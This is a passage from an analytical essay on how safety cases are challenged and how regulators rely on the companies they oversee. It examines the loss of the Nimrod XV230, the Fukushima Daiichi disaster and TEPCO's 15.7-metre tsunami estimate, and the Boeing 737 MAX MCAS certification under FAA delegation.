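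Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004 the cooling pack's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks the rupture should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case had four months left, so there was time to ask whether a fire hazard from the same ducting was tolerable. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, were best placed to answer, but none of them had any part in drawing up the case, and very few knew that it existed.

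Lack of access was therefore not the main obstacle. The ministry owned the aircraft, employed the people who flew and maintained it, and had paid for the reports. Few challengers of a safety case are so well placed. BAE Systems' silence mattered because it misled people who relied on the meetings. But unlike the robot firm in the earlier example, which withheld its bad trials, BAE Systems had included the hazards it had not finished assessing in the work it handed over.

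The distinction between a broken rule and a missing condition also applies here. If Haddon-Cave is right that the non-disclosure was deliberate, BAE Systems broke the principle against insincere contributions. The project team and QinetiQ failed in the duties of their jobs by keeping quiet, but they broke no rule of critical discussion, because no rule obliges anyone to doubt.

### "Safe anyway"

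Haddon-Cave attributes the lack of questions to a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. The experiment with syllogisms found that people tend to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe. Here the belief was so strong that those involved hardly looked at the argument.

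Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but less than it seems. If a design flaw destroys one aircraft in a fleet every 30 years on average, the chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss is still about 37% (e⁻¹). At one loss per decade, the chance would be only 5% (e⁻³), so a clean record is evidence against a rate as high as that, but it can't show that the design is sound. Conditions also changed over the 30 years. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and Haddon-Cave considers an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel. From the late 1990s the RAF was flying the ageing aircraft harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

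The usual form of a safety case can encourage the same attitude. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases are written to argue that a system is safe, when they should examine what might make it unsafe. He gave a similar warning about goal-structured notation, which draws a safety argument as a tree of claims and evidence, because the top claim is that the system is safe and everything below exists to support it. He also cited Tim Kelly of the University of York, who says that a safety case needs one person skilled at building it and another skilled at attacking its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing.

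The complacency extended beyond the Nimrod and the RAF. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began to report in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started, had heard similar evidence about railway safety cases. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The coroner went further and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected the remark and blamed structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. Complacency could explain careless work by BAE Systems, but it is harder to explain by complacency alone his finding that the company concealed how much work it had left undone. A company that does this has at least some idea that its work is inadequate. In practice, a proponent's attitude can be judged by what it does when a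 result goes against it, and on Haddon-Cave's account BAE Systems failed that test.

### Competence and pressure

The project team also lacked competence. It had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. Haddon-Cave concluded in the executive summary that the team never acted as an intelligent customer and had "outsourced its thinking". It had in effect left approval to the manufacturer, though without the formal delegation that civil aviation authorities use. But counting the open hazards took no special expertise, and a more expert team with the same faith in the aircraft might also have left the reports unread.

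Pressure on the ministry came mainly from its budget. Chapter 13 of the Review describes a target of cutting the Defence Logistics Organisation's output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, amid repeated reorganisations. An internal report on the Nimrod had warned in 1998 about shrinking resources and growing demands. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance, that promotion had once depended on mastering airworthiness, but by 2004 it depended on mastering the budget. Such incentives could discourage questions about the Nimrod without anyone forbidding them.

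The executive summary reports no threat against QinetiQ. It calls the company's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant", which suggests that QinetiQ was free to object and did not try. Cuts at the ministry may explain some of the project team's inattention, but they are a poor excuse for QinetiQ, as an adviser, signing without reading. Attitude best explains what the three organisations had in common, and a bigger budget might only have produced more paperwork.

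### What changed afterwards

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but bring them back in-house, give front-line maintainers and operators a major role in writing them, and make them short and easy to understand. He also proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" to show that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

The new name, Risk Case, addresses the attitude directly, and the role for operators would bring in people who knew about leaks and had the most to lose. Taking the work in-house is less clearly an improvement, because Haddon-Cave proposed that the regulator should own each Risk Case, and a regulator can hardly challenge a document it owns independently.

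In December 2009, *Nimrod Review: Statement by Mr Charles Haddon-Cave QC* (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator for military flying, in April 2010. The new name for safety cases did not last, if the ministry ever adopted it. The regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, calls them "Air System Safety Cases", though it includes the mistakes of the Nimrod case as common pitfalls. Slides by the Military Aviation Authority (2014) put more weight on certification, which requires a competent organisation to show that a design or modification meets a defined standard. Certification could catch a dangerous duct long before anyone writes a safety case about it.

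BAE Systems first responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. A day later, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and apologised unreservedly. The statement does not mention the charge of deliberate non-disclosure. The review that made this charge lacked the statutory powers of a public inquiry and sat in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry. The London Review of Books nevertheless thought the review's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

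QinetiQ's chief executive stood down the day after the Review appeared, and the company told City AM that his departure was unconnected. It commissioned Sir Robert Nelson to examine the criticisms and consider how to make its safety work properly independent. In April 2010 it announced a new post of Group Safety Director on Nelson's recommendation (GovConWire, 2010). A safety director can require staff to read what they sign, but QinetiQ's customers still decide what they ask it to check.

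It is hard to tell whether the reforms worked. In November 2016, news broke that the RAF had effectively grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious faults in the electrical wiring and cabin conditioning. Eleven months later, a seminar on ageing military aircraft discussed poor wiring maintenance and the Sentry's continued use of an insulation material that had fed a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance wrote that this "does cause one to question progress since 2006", though it also saw clear improvement under a new airworthiness official and new safety advisers. The grounding is mildly encouraging because the RAF stopped flying when an inspection found a danger, whereas the Nimrod project team had called a danger tolerable.

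## Fukushima Daiichi and the regulator that relied on its operator

QinetiQ had the Nimrod reports but signed without reading them. Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), lacked the most worrying document about the Fukushima Daiichi power plant for nearly three years. In 2008 engineers at the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. According to NISA, TEPCO reported this work to it on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres into the plant. The water disabled the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

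### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Its officials changed posts within the ministry every few years, so the same person might regulate reactors in one job and promote them in the next. Few stayed long enough to become experts, whereas an engineer at TEPCO could spend a career on its reactors. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the cabinet set up in May 2011, noted in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that NISA's few staff had to put domestic paperwork first and had little contact with foreign regulators. The committee wanted the next regulator to have more people and more specialised skills.

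The Washington Times (2011) reported that NISA inspected plants every 13 months and checked safety measures every quarter, always with advance notice. After it emerged in 2002 that TEPCO was misrepresenting inspection videotapes and other records, the government raised the maximum fine for a false report to $1.2 million, but by May 2011 no utility had received that penalty.

TEPCO also relied on the government. International House of Japan (2026) recounts that a private inquiry in 2012 criticised the system in which companies carried out national nuclear policy, because it let them answer any complaint by saying that they had met the government's standards. For tsunamis, the standard that the government accepted was a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in 2002. NISA trusted TEPCO to apply the method properly, and TEPCO could treat NISA's acceptance of the method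 as proof that it had done enough, so neither had much reason to ask whether the method missed something.

### From an earthquake forecast to a 15.7-metre wave

In July 2002 a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast. The body concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises a far larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

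In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated what would happen if an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, like the one that devastated the coast further north in 1896, struck off Fukushima. It would produce waves between 8.4 and 15.7 metres high, according to Japan Press Weekly (2011). The reactors that later melted down stood on ground only about 10 metres above the sea.

Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) reports that Sakae Muto, a senior executive in TEPCO's nuclear business, heard the result in June 2008, but the board did not discuss it. TEPCO's own timeline records that it asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the assumptions about where such earthquakes could start, and kept using the 2002 method in the meantime. Asking a learned society about a disputed assumption was reasonable, but it is much harder to defend leaving the plant unchanged during the review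 without telling the regulator why a review was needed.

NISA did learn of a different warning. Geologists had been reconstructing the Jogan tsunami, which struck the same coast in the ninth century. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why an official panel on nuclear regulation had not addressed it. According to TEPCO's timeline, the company explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA that August and September. But TEPCO was then rechecking its plants against new earthquake guidelines, and had left tsunamis out of its interim report, to be covered in the final one. NISA waited for the final report, which TEPCO had still not submitted when the 2011 tsunami struck.

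A NISA official who had heard about the Jogan research asked for the meeting of 7 March 2011. He later described it as polite and perfunctory, and thought it had lasted 30 or 40 minutes. NISA's Yoshinori Moriyama told reporters that August that TEPCO's paper for the meeting had put the possible tsunami height above 10 metres, and Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11* adds that nobody took immediate action. NISA and TEPCO disagree about whether NISA gave any instructions that day. The disagreement hardly matters, since the three years before the meeting had already been lost and nobody could have protected the plant in the four days before the tsunami.

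### What NISA could have asked

By 2008, NISA's own technical support body had apparently worked out what a 15-metre tsunami could do to a nuclear plant. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* cites the body's published annual reports, one of which considered such a wave striking a plant behind a 13-metre breakwater, with reactors similar in size to two of those at Fukushima Daiichi. According to that report, the plant would lose all power, including its emergency generators, and the core would melt. If Greenpeace summarises the report correctly, the regulator's side knew the consequences of a 15-metre wave and TEPCO knew that one was conceivable at Fukushima, but the two had not put these facts together.

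NISA could also have asked how likely the wave was. TEPCO had estimated a chance of around 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) a year that a tsunami would be higher than the plant was designed for, and considered the risk low. The long-term evaluation put the chance of a tsunami earthquake in any one stretch of the trench, such as the one off Fukushima, at about 6% in 30 years, or roughly 0.2% a year. Someone who gave the evaluation only a 50% chance of being right would still get 0.1% a year, ten times TEPCO's figure. Some of those earthquakes would have sent a smaller wave, so the gap does not prove that TEPCO was wrong, but NISA should have required TEPCO to explain it.

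The most useful question was probably what TEPCO could do before the civil engineers reported. A sea wall takes years to build, but watertight doors or a spare power supply on higher ground would have been quicker to install and would have helped against a wave of almost any height.

NISA could have started this discussion without TEPCO's figure. The evaluation was public, and NISA could have ordered TEPCO to run the calculation at any time after 2002. But it could not draw a conclusion from TEPCO's silence, because it did not know that TEPCO had a result to report.

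### Capture or honest reliance?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. In honest reliance, the regulator still wants the truth but takes the operator's word because it cannot check. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the regulator keeps agreeing with the operator. But a regulator that only lacked information will act on bad news when it arrives, while a captured one will find reasons to wait.

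Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own investigators, the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). They reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. One section of their report is titled "Regulatory Agency Made Captive of TEPCO and FEPCO". FEPCO is the electric utilities' federation.

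NAIIC's evidence included the federation's lobbying against stricter rules and the regulators' habit of asking what operators intended before introducing a new rule. In one example, the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second government body that oversaw NISA's work, told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all power at a plant, which is what later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. It then asked the operators to write the justification. This seems to me the most damaging evidence, because a regulator short of expertise may well ask an operator for facts, but it has no honest reason to ask for arguments for a conclusion it has already reached.

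The lobbying is weaker evidence. A GEPR commentary (2012) disputed the idea that capture was "made in Japan", pointing out that American power companies lobby harder and file many lawsuits against their regulator. Lobbying does less harm when a regulator has its own specialists who can tell a good technical objection from a bad one, as Britain's nuclear inspectors are supposed to be able to do.

The evidence on the tsunami is mixed. NISA can't be blamed for ignoring a figure that TEPCO had not given it. But it knew about the Jogan tsunami from 2009 and put off dealing with it, which looks more like capture, or like what the Investigation Committee called a "myth of safety", the belief among operators and government that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. The Nimrod's reviewers had a similar faith in their aircraft. An official who shares that faith, and has no calculation of his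 own to set against the operator's, may do nothing even if he is neither corrupt nor intimidated. If TEPCO had had a duty to disclose, NISA would have received the 15.7-metre figure in 2008, but its handling of Jogan gives little reason to think that it would have acted quickly.

### A disputed calculation

TEPCO denied that it had predicted the disaster. Its spokesman described the 2008 work as a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. He had a point, because no one had a model of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so the engineers had borrowed one from elsewhere.

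Seismologists also disagreed about whether a tsunami earthquake could occur off Fukushima, according to interviews with several of them described in the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. Before 2011, they had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the trench. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who believed a tsunami earthquake could occur off Fukushima, argued that the historical record was too short to rule it out. The government's Central Disaster Management Council nevertheless left such earthquakes out of its disaster planning, after its secretariat argued that nobody could affirm that a large earthquake was coming where none was on record. TEPCO could fairly say that the state had not acted on the evaluation either.

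The close match between 15.7 metres and the real wave was also partly luck. Some researchers now think the 2011 earthquake was two types in one, the first near the trench and the second closer to land, a combination no one had envisaged. Shimazaki later withdrew his explanation of why tsunami earthquakes occur.

All this makes the calculation weaker as a prediction, but it was still a valid reason for doubt. The burden of proof lay with TEPCO, which couldn't meet an objection merely by showing that experts disagreed about it. If half of them thought the sea could flood the site, the company had to address that risk.

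### What the courts decided

Judges had to decide instead whether particular people should go to prison or pay. In the only criminal case, the Tokyo District Court in 2019 acquitted Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro, of negligence. The High Court upheld the acquittals, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. Katsumata died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, according to the anti-nuclear group CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*.

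TEPCO's shareholders were more successful at first. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, believed to be the largest award in a Japanese civil suit. The shareholders had argued that the executives should have listened to the research and taken steps such as moving an emergency power source to higher ground, Taipei Times (2025) reported. According to UNB, the 2022 ruling was the only one to hold former executives liable. The Tokyo High Court overturned it on 6 June 2025. The judges found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, and that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

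Evacuees have also sued the state for failing to regulate TEPCO. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable. It reasoned that a sea wall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger and came from a wider range of directions. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more of these lawsuits, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Lower courts have followed these rulings. 张 (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reported for Xinhua that the Osaka District Court on 2 September 2026 rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees because regulation could hardly have prevented the accident, but ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about ¥90 million in total. TEPCO lost again in October, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Japanese law makes a nuclear operator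 pay for the damage it causes whether or not it was negligent, so these awards don't contradict the rulings in favour of the executives.

The reasoning about the sea wall is questionable because it assumes the regulator would have demanded a wall. If the regulator had asked how the plant would keep its power once water came over the wall, the operator might have made rooms watertight instead. The High Court's finding on foresight does not excuse NISA either, because NISA needed far less certainty to ask a question than a court needs to order four people to pay ruinous damages.

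### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA is run by five commissioners and is separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law restricts its staff from moving back to posts that promote the industry. In 2014 it absorbed NISA's technical support body, which brought in specialists. Since 2013 it has been able to apply new safety standards to old reactors, so it no longer has to wait for operators to act voluntarily on a discovery like the Jogan tsunami.

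The NRA has shown that it can refuse a restart. In November 2024 it rejected one at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Its reviewers had earlier read the operator's submissions closely enough to notice that it had rewritten descriptions of rock samples. Two reactors at Shika, further up the same coast, have been idle since 2011, and the NRA is still reviewing one of them.

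Its independence looked less secure in February 2023, when the government wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years. The commissioners approved the necessary rule change by four votes to one, with Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voting against. One of the four who voted in favour complained that an outside deadline had rushed them. The politicians' timetable put pressure on the commissioners even though no one had threatened them or changed their legal powers. There will probably be more such timetables, because the government is keen to revive nuclear power.

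Errors by the NRA would now be hard to catch, because courts rely on its reviews. In March 2026 a court in Toyama refused to stop the planned restart at Shika. The presiding judge said that managers would not normally breach their duty by restarting reactors "after experts examined safety", according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*. The experts depend on operators for much of the data about the ground under a plant. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reported that two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in September 2026 in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data. False data can mislead even an independent and competent regulator, unless the regulator can take some of the measurements itself or compare the operator's submissions with the original records.

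## The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Aviation regulators do little of the checking themselves. In the United States, the manufacturer's employees do much of it on the government's behalf, so the company making a safety case also supplies many of the people who challenge it. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner showed how this can fail. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On each flight, a single faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

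Two investigations examined how the aircraft had passed its review. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and it is much harsher in tone, but the two reports agree on most of the points relevant here.

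### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

An airliner's manufacturer must show that the design complies with the safety regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate such findings to qualified private people. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which began in 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. During the 737 MAX project these employees were called authorized representatives. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk matters and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

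The FAA accepts delegated certification mainly because it has too few specialists to do the work itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, against about 1,500 in Boeing's unit. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work, who had to supervise the unit and also make the findings the FAA had not delegated.

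Delegation also grew as the project went on. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, but 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the initial share higher, at about 40% of the certification plans, but also describes an increase over time. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety documents on the software involved in the crashes, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

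### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the aircraft's nose was angled too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It measured this angle with one of two sensors on the outside of the fuselage.

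Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, in which the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour close to a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too. At low speed the air pushes less hard on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers of the programme approved a version that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

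One of the two managers, the chief project engineer, later told the House committee's staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had struggled with a false activation in a simulator. He said he had relied on his engineers. Hardwig's chain of trust therefore had a weak link inside Boeing before the FAA was involved.

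### What the FAA was told

About three hours after the managers approved the new version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. The official agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA officials who authorised the removal learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether the pilot who sent the email knew about it. Without that information, the FAA board responsible for pilot training couldn't properly judge what training pilots needed.

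The FAA knew about MCAS from Boeing, and some of the information Boeing provided described the system as new. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this information had gone in fragments to disconnected groups within the FAA, which made its significance hard to see. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary system safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to low speed. It also did not consistently update the functional hazard assessment, which sets out how a function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The House committee adds that Boeing did not reanalyse single or multiple failures of MCAS after the redesign.

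Even an updated hazard assessment might have reached the FAA too late. Boeing submitted only a summary, when the FAA could no longer influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, were in internal documents called coordination sheets, which the FAA did not read.

The FAA also gave up some of the access it had. In April 2015 it reserved approval of the stabiliser's safety assessment for itself. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the flight control computer's safety assessment because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing's unit approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft that March. The FAA did better than QinetiQ had on the Nimrod, because it read enough to find errors, but it still left the last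 check to Boeing.

### The questions that went unasked

FAA engineers who knew about the low-speed version could have asked at least four questions:

- Can the pilots overcome MCAS at its new limits? They raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that a formal FAA paper on this unusual use of the stabiliser would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The certification process produced 88 such papers on the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.
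- What if the sensor is wrong? A second sensor was already on the aircraft, so the obvious follow-up was why MCAS did not compare the two.
- What if MCAS activates again after the pilot has corrected it? On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.
- How quickly will a pilot who has never heard of MCAS work out what is happening?

Boeing assumed that a pilot would take about four seconds to react if MCAS activated wrongly. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and part of it dated from the 1960s. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events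 they expected.

Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it, and Boeing replied that it had not been required to share the sheets. One slow reaction doesn't show how most pilots would respond, but it was a good reason to run more trials with pilots who weren't warned beforehand.

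The assessment's arithmetic also needed questioning. An MCAS failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 million. To meet this target, the safety assessment multiplied the probability of a failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain flying conditions, which allowed the system itself to fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that the 1-in-1,000 figure in the FAA guidance Boeing had used was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a reliability target.

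The FAA could have asked some of these questions without knowing about the redesign. When it first heard of MCAS, it could have asked about the sensor and about pilots' reactions, although the certification documents did not make the system's inputs and limits clear. Shortly before approving the aircraft, it could also have asked what had changed since each assessment was written. The House committee blames the FAA for not asking enough, and the criticism seems fair for at least that question. But the FAA could not have asked whether pilots could overcome the new limits without knowing about them.

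### The right question, asked inside Boeing

In December 2015 an authorized representative at Boeing asked by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an adviser in the unit asked what would happen if the sensor reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told it was not, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabiliser far out of position, as happened in both crashes.

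These people were competent to ask questions and had far better access than the FAA. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes, and that the representative who raised them did not pass them on to the FAA. It also found that at least four representatives knew about the simulator test and that none reported it. Not all of these failures to report broke FAA rules. In the terms used for critical discussion, the main fault was a missing condition, because nobody had given the representatives a clear duty to pass on doubts that their colleagues had dismissed.

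Boeing's procedures made it harder for representatives to go to the FAA voluntarily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only on technical matters, to understand an FAA method better, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. A representative who doubted a colleague's answer and asked the FAA would therefore have had to tell Boeing, which employed them both, that she had done so.

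### What a delay would have cost

Boeing's 737 MAX was competing with the Airbus A320neo, another fuel-efficient airliner. Managers kept a conference-room clock that counted down to the 737 MAX's milestones, and Boeing cut the hours for testing the aircraft's electronics to save money. One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one without simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt.

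Boeing had a financial reason to pursue this goal, because its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million with this one customer, and nearly $400 million or more if Southwest exercised every option. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's management rejected a safety feature that would have compared measured airspeed with a computed value, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

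The same goal influenced how Boeing described MCAS. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS's novelty could lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser. The committee concedes that this was technically accurate. But the wording affected which questions the FAA would think to ask, and an authorized representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, agreed to it.

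In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of the respondents, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey recorded perceptions, and respondents may not have been typical, so it can't show how many findings pressure changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review independently found signs of undue pressure on representatives who worked on the 737 MAX. Pressure need not have involved threats. The representative at the 2013 meeting may simply have shared the programme's goals.

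The House committee says that the FAA had succumbed to regulatory capture, as investigators also said of Japan's nuclear regulator. Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their specialists on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX and on lightning protection in the Boeing 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 54% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought that it delegated too much, and 56% saw too much outside influence. These staff knew about the crashes, which probably made them more critical. But in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, FAA unions had already warned that it contradicted human nature to assume that a company with a large financial incentive would always make the right findings.

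### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The engineers who design an aircraft know it better than any official could, and their advantage grows as aircraft become more complex. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator was adequately involved, but that the FAA had not been adequately involved with MCAS.

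The safety record was also very good. From 2010 to 2018, over around 90 million flights, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline. This makes it hard to argue that delegation generally produces dangerous aircraft, but pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record, and many of the aircraft in service were designed before the ODA programme was fully in force in 2009. Regulators grounded two aircraft that Boeing developed under the programme, the 737 MAX and, after battery fires, the 787. Two cases are too few to condemn the programme, and the House committee accepts that delegation did not cause all the problems with these aircraft.

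The expertise of Boeing's engineers is a better reason to have them do the analysis than to let them approve it. They could explain their work to the FAA and leave the decision to its staff. The FAA would then need many more specialists, or manufacturers would wait longer for certification. Delegation is partly a way to avoid these problems, which may well justify it for routine parts, but they did not justify it for software that can push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

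### New rules and renewed delegation

The first remedy applied only to MCAS, not to future unfamiliar systems. Boeing changed the software to use both sensors. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency decided it needed a separate team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign. This gave MCAS the independent review it should have had in 2016.

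Congress addressed the wider problem in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and about any later material changes to what they have submitted. It also restricts the FAA from delegating the certification of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report the low-speed version of MCAS. But the rules still depend on the company to recognise that a change is material, and Boeing's engineers had persuaded themselves that repeated activation was not a safety issue.

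The act makes it unlawful for a company's supervisors to interfere with employees who are acting for the FAA, and it gives the FAA a say in who those employees are. In a December 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing had agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company, but less than a year later, 39% of the representatives who answered the survey reported undue pressure. The legal ban is stronger than that promise, but the FAA can enforce it only if someone reports the interference, and 29% of respondents had been afraid to do so.

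In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the unit member had judged that the aircraft did not comply. If the allegation is right, the ban had not ended the pressure, but the unit member had still reached an independent judgement and the FAA had learned of the pressure.

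Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA had withdrawn this delegated power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The certificates cover whether each finished aircraft is fit to fly, not whether its design is sound, so the arrangement would not catch another design flaw like MCAS. But it does let the FAA compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's inspectors on similar aircraft, and withdraw the power again if Boeing's inspectors miss too much.

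## Britain's nuclear regulator and the design of the UK EPR reactor

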